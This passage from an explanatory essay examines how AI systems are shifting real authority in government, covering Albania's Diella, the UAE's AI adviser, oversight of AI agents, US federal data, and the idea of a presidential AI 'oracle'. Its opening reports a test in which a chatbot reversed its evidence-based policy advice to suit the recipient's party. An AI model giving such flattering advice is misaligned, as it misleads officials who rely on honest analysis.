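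AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests of how chatbots respond to prompts like those an official might write. One prompt asked for evidence-based advice for a politician. When AlgorithmWatch changed only the politician, from a member of one large German party to a member of another, the chatbot reversed its answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported, making it more agreeable to the recipient. This didn't happen every time, and the tests don't show that any ministry has received such advice. But official guidance often encourages staff to tell a chatbot who will read the result, as this prompt did.

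### Systems with a seat in government

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a digital assistant with a human face, as a minister. Michael Livermore's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that the government announced Diella would choose the suppliers for all public contracts, worth more than $1 billion a year. But later that month TRT Balkan (2025) reported that Diella remained "a supervised workflow tool". The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person still held the formal authority.

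If Diella did choose suppliers alone, much of the real authority would belong to whoever set its criteria. Suppose one bidder scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, and another scores 70 and 85. If price counts for 60% and quality for 40%, the first bidder wins by 78 to 76. If they count equally, the second wins by 77.5 to 75. Somebody could therefore favour the second bidder by adjusting the weights before the contest, without bribing an official or altering a bid. Automation could still reduce corruption if the weights are public and fixed in advance.

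The United Arab Emirates has given its system a more modest role. In June 2025 the country's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, analysing decisions and giving technical advice. An adviser has no right to decide, so any real authority the system has depends on how often ministers follow advice they cannot check. The innovation charity Nesta argues that governments appointing such "virtual leaders" need clear lines of human responsibility that auditors can follow.

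An AI system's title is a poor guide to its power. Canada's decision tree has no title and is little known, but it makes findings of eligibility by itself. The Emirati adviser has less authority over a case than that, and so does Diella if it is supervised as TRT Balkan described.

### Oversight of AI agents

An AI agent can carry out a series of steps, often using databases that belong to several departments. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public agencies are organised to supervise such agents. They interviewed six German officials from six agencies.

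Specialist units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility often had the power to veto a project. They became involved at particular moments, such as when a team started a project or wanted to use a new kind of data. Oversight mostly stopped after approval. That can work for a system that does the same thing every day, but an AI agent may take different steps in each case, and the data protection unit could not feasibly approve every one.

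Some officials also admitted to reducing a project's scope before the specialist units saw it. Because of this self-censorship, which Aghion and Tirole warned about, a count of vetoes would understate the units' influence.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using AI agents must do more of the continuous oversight, with some central supervision. But staff in those departments already have heavy workloads and, according to the interviewees, few digital skills. They could become formally responsible for an AI agent that they have no time to watch. Real authority would then lie mainly with whoever configures the agent, a role that Shariff calls "Agent Design and Configuration Authority". The six interviewees, recruited through a course on AI, can't represent German government, and they mostly described how agencies handle other digital projects, so this is a reasoned forecast.

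Most rules also rely on somebody being able to reconstruct what happened. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that current policies depend on identifying, when an AI agent acts, who is responsible, what authority that person gave and what data the agent used. It proposes registering each agent along with the limits of its authority. A register would help an inquiry find the person who gave permission, but it would not show whether that person understood what the agent might do.

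### What official inventories and staffing figures measure

The United States publishes an inventory of how federal agencies use AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the inventory listed 3,611 uses on 13 April 2026, but agencies had deployed or were piloting only about half of them (1,818).

Even the smaller number is a poor measure of authority, because a program that transcribes meetings and one that screens benefit claims each count as one use. To trace real authority, an outsider would also need to know how many decisions each system affects, who can change its settings, whether a supplier controls it and how often officials depart from its advice.

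Staffing records could reveal a shift from caseworkers to designers and other specialists. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, examined employment in US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. They used a score for how closely each occupation's tasks match what AI can do, and averaged these scores across an agency's staff:

agency's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of staff × occupation's score).

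When an agency's exposure rose, the share of its staff in routine jobs tended to fall. In the main estimate, a 0.1 rise in exposure went with a fall of about 3 percentage points in that share. Specialist jobs grew in more exposed agencies.

The occupational scores never change, so an agency's exposure changes only when its mix of staff does. A rise in exposure alongside a fall in the routine share therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is replacing clerks. Suppose an agency has 50 maintenance workers with a score of 0 and 50 analysts with a score of 1. If it replaces ten of the maintenance workers with analysts, its exposure rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and its routine share falls from 50% to 40%, even if nobody there uses AI.

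Pieroni and Rossello Roig state that they measure exposure to AI rather than its use, and that their results do not show what AI caused. The figures could reflect discretion moving to specialists, but they could also reflect agencies contracting out maintenance or hiring more lawyers. Exposure rose steadily at the Department of Veterans Affairs, while at the Social Security Administration, which pays benefits, it fell before partly recovering.

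### Presidential control and officials' resistance

An elected leader who can't get officials to carry out a policy has formal authority without real authority. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks AI could change this in the United States. In an interview with Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the main limit on a president's control is managerial. Even a president who could dismiss any agency head couldn't supervise millions of employees.

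Rozenshtein imagines an "oracle" that learns the president's preferences from speeches and other public statements. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and use the president's reactions to correct the oracle. Officials would have to consult it before adopting a policy. AI could also decide routine cases, such as benefit claims, according to settings chosen at the top. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* similarly describes AI as a "cognitive proxy" that could convey a president's preferences to every level of government.

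The democratic argument for such a system is that voters chose the president, not the officials. Rozenshtein is mainly making a prediction, though, and expects some of the results to be bad. The technical part of the prediction has held up well. In the interview, Rozenshtein described AI agents working for minutes at a time, and they now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

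Goldsmith raises the harder problem that a president may have unstable preferences, or none, on a particular question. Presidents also learn from deliberation among agencies, which can bring up facts they didn't know. Rozenshtein replies that the oracle only has to do better than the present system, and that even a 10% increase in presidential control would matter a great deal.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led informally in 2025, made a crude attempt at this kind of control when it emailed federal employees to ask what they had done that week. Rozenshtein, citing press reports, says DOGE set up a language model to process the replies, but does not know how far this effort got. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI in Government* that DOGE's vision was more about consolidating power than helping the public, though another administration could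 put the same technology to better use. DOGE's staff have continued to speed up automation in several agencies, according to the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or not AI government is already here* (2026).

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that officials at every level have to reconcile conflicting goals as well as carry out orders. They think the plan for DOGE overlooked this by assuming that officials distort their leaders' orders and that obedient software would solve the problem. In the 1930s, for example, America's Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. Software could propose a balance, but no amount of data about the president's past statements can prove it is the right one.

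Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that language models are reliable enough for such work, an objection that may not apply to better models. The point about conflicting goals is stronger because, however capable the model is, a president who let it choose would be handing a political decision to whoever trained it.

Officials could also learn to manipulate a language model that their leaders rely on. China's leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and some officials responded by distorting the statistics. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if leaders relied on a language model's reports instead, officials would shape the documents it reads. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether senior or junior officials will gain. AlgorithmWatch's test suggests that officials could also influence the model's answers by rewording their questions. A senior Pentagon official already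 wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy.

Livermore objects even to an oracle that works perfectly. In Livermore's view, a liberal democracy relies on officials who argue, delay and demand reasons, because this makes it harder for a leader to abuse power. Principal-agent theory usually treats such departures from the principal's wishes as failures. Livermore uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms support institutions where people can still resist in these ways, and "algoarchy" for one in which algorithms remove those opportunities and a few people control a far more powerful state. Having isolated employees click "approve" would not prevent algoarchy, since they have nobody to argue with.

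Livermore accepts that Albania may be right to automate procurement, given its history of corruption, but sees a drawback even there. Officials who award contracts can use their discretion to respond to local pressure and build alliances that challenge the governing coalition. They can also use it to favour relatives, and a rule that prevents such favouritism may also stop them from responding to local pressure or building those alliances.

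A more obedient civil service would not have helped with Robodebt, because officials were already working hard to deliver what ministers wanted. Some people inside the government did object, but the scheme continued. Human resistance therefore protects the public only when an objection reaches somebody with the power and the will to act on it. The objections did leave the Royal Commission a written record of warnings, which software applying the averaging rule would not have produced.
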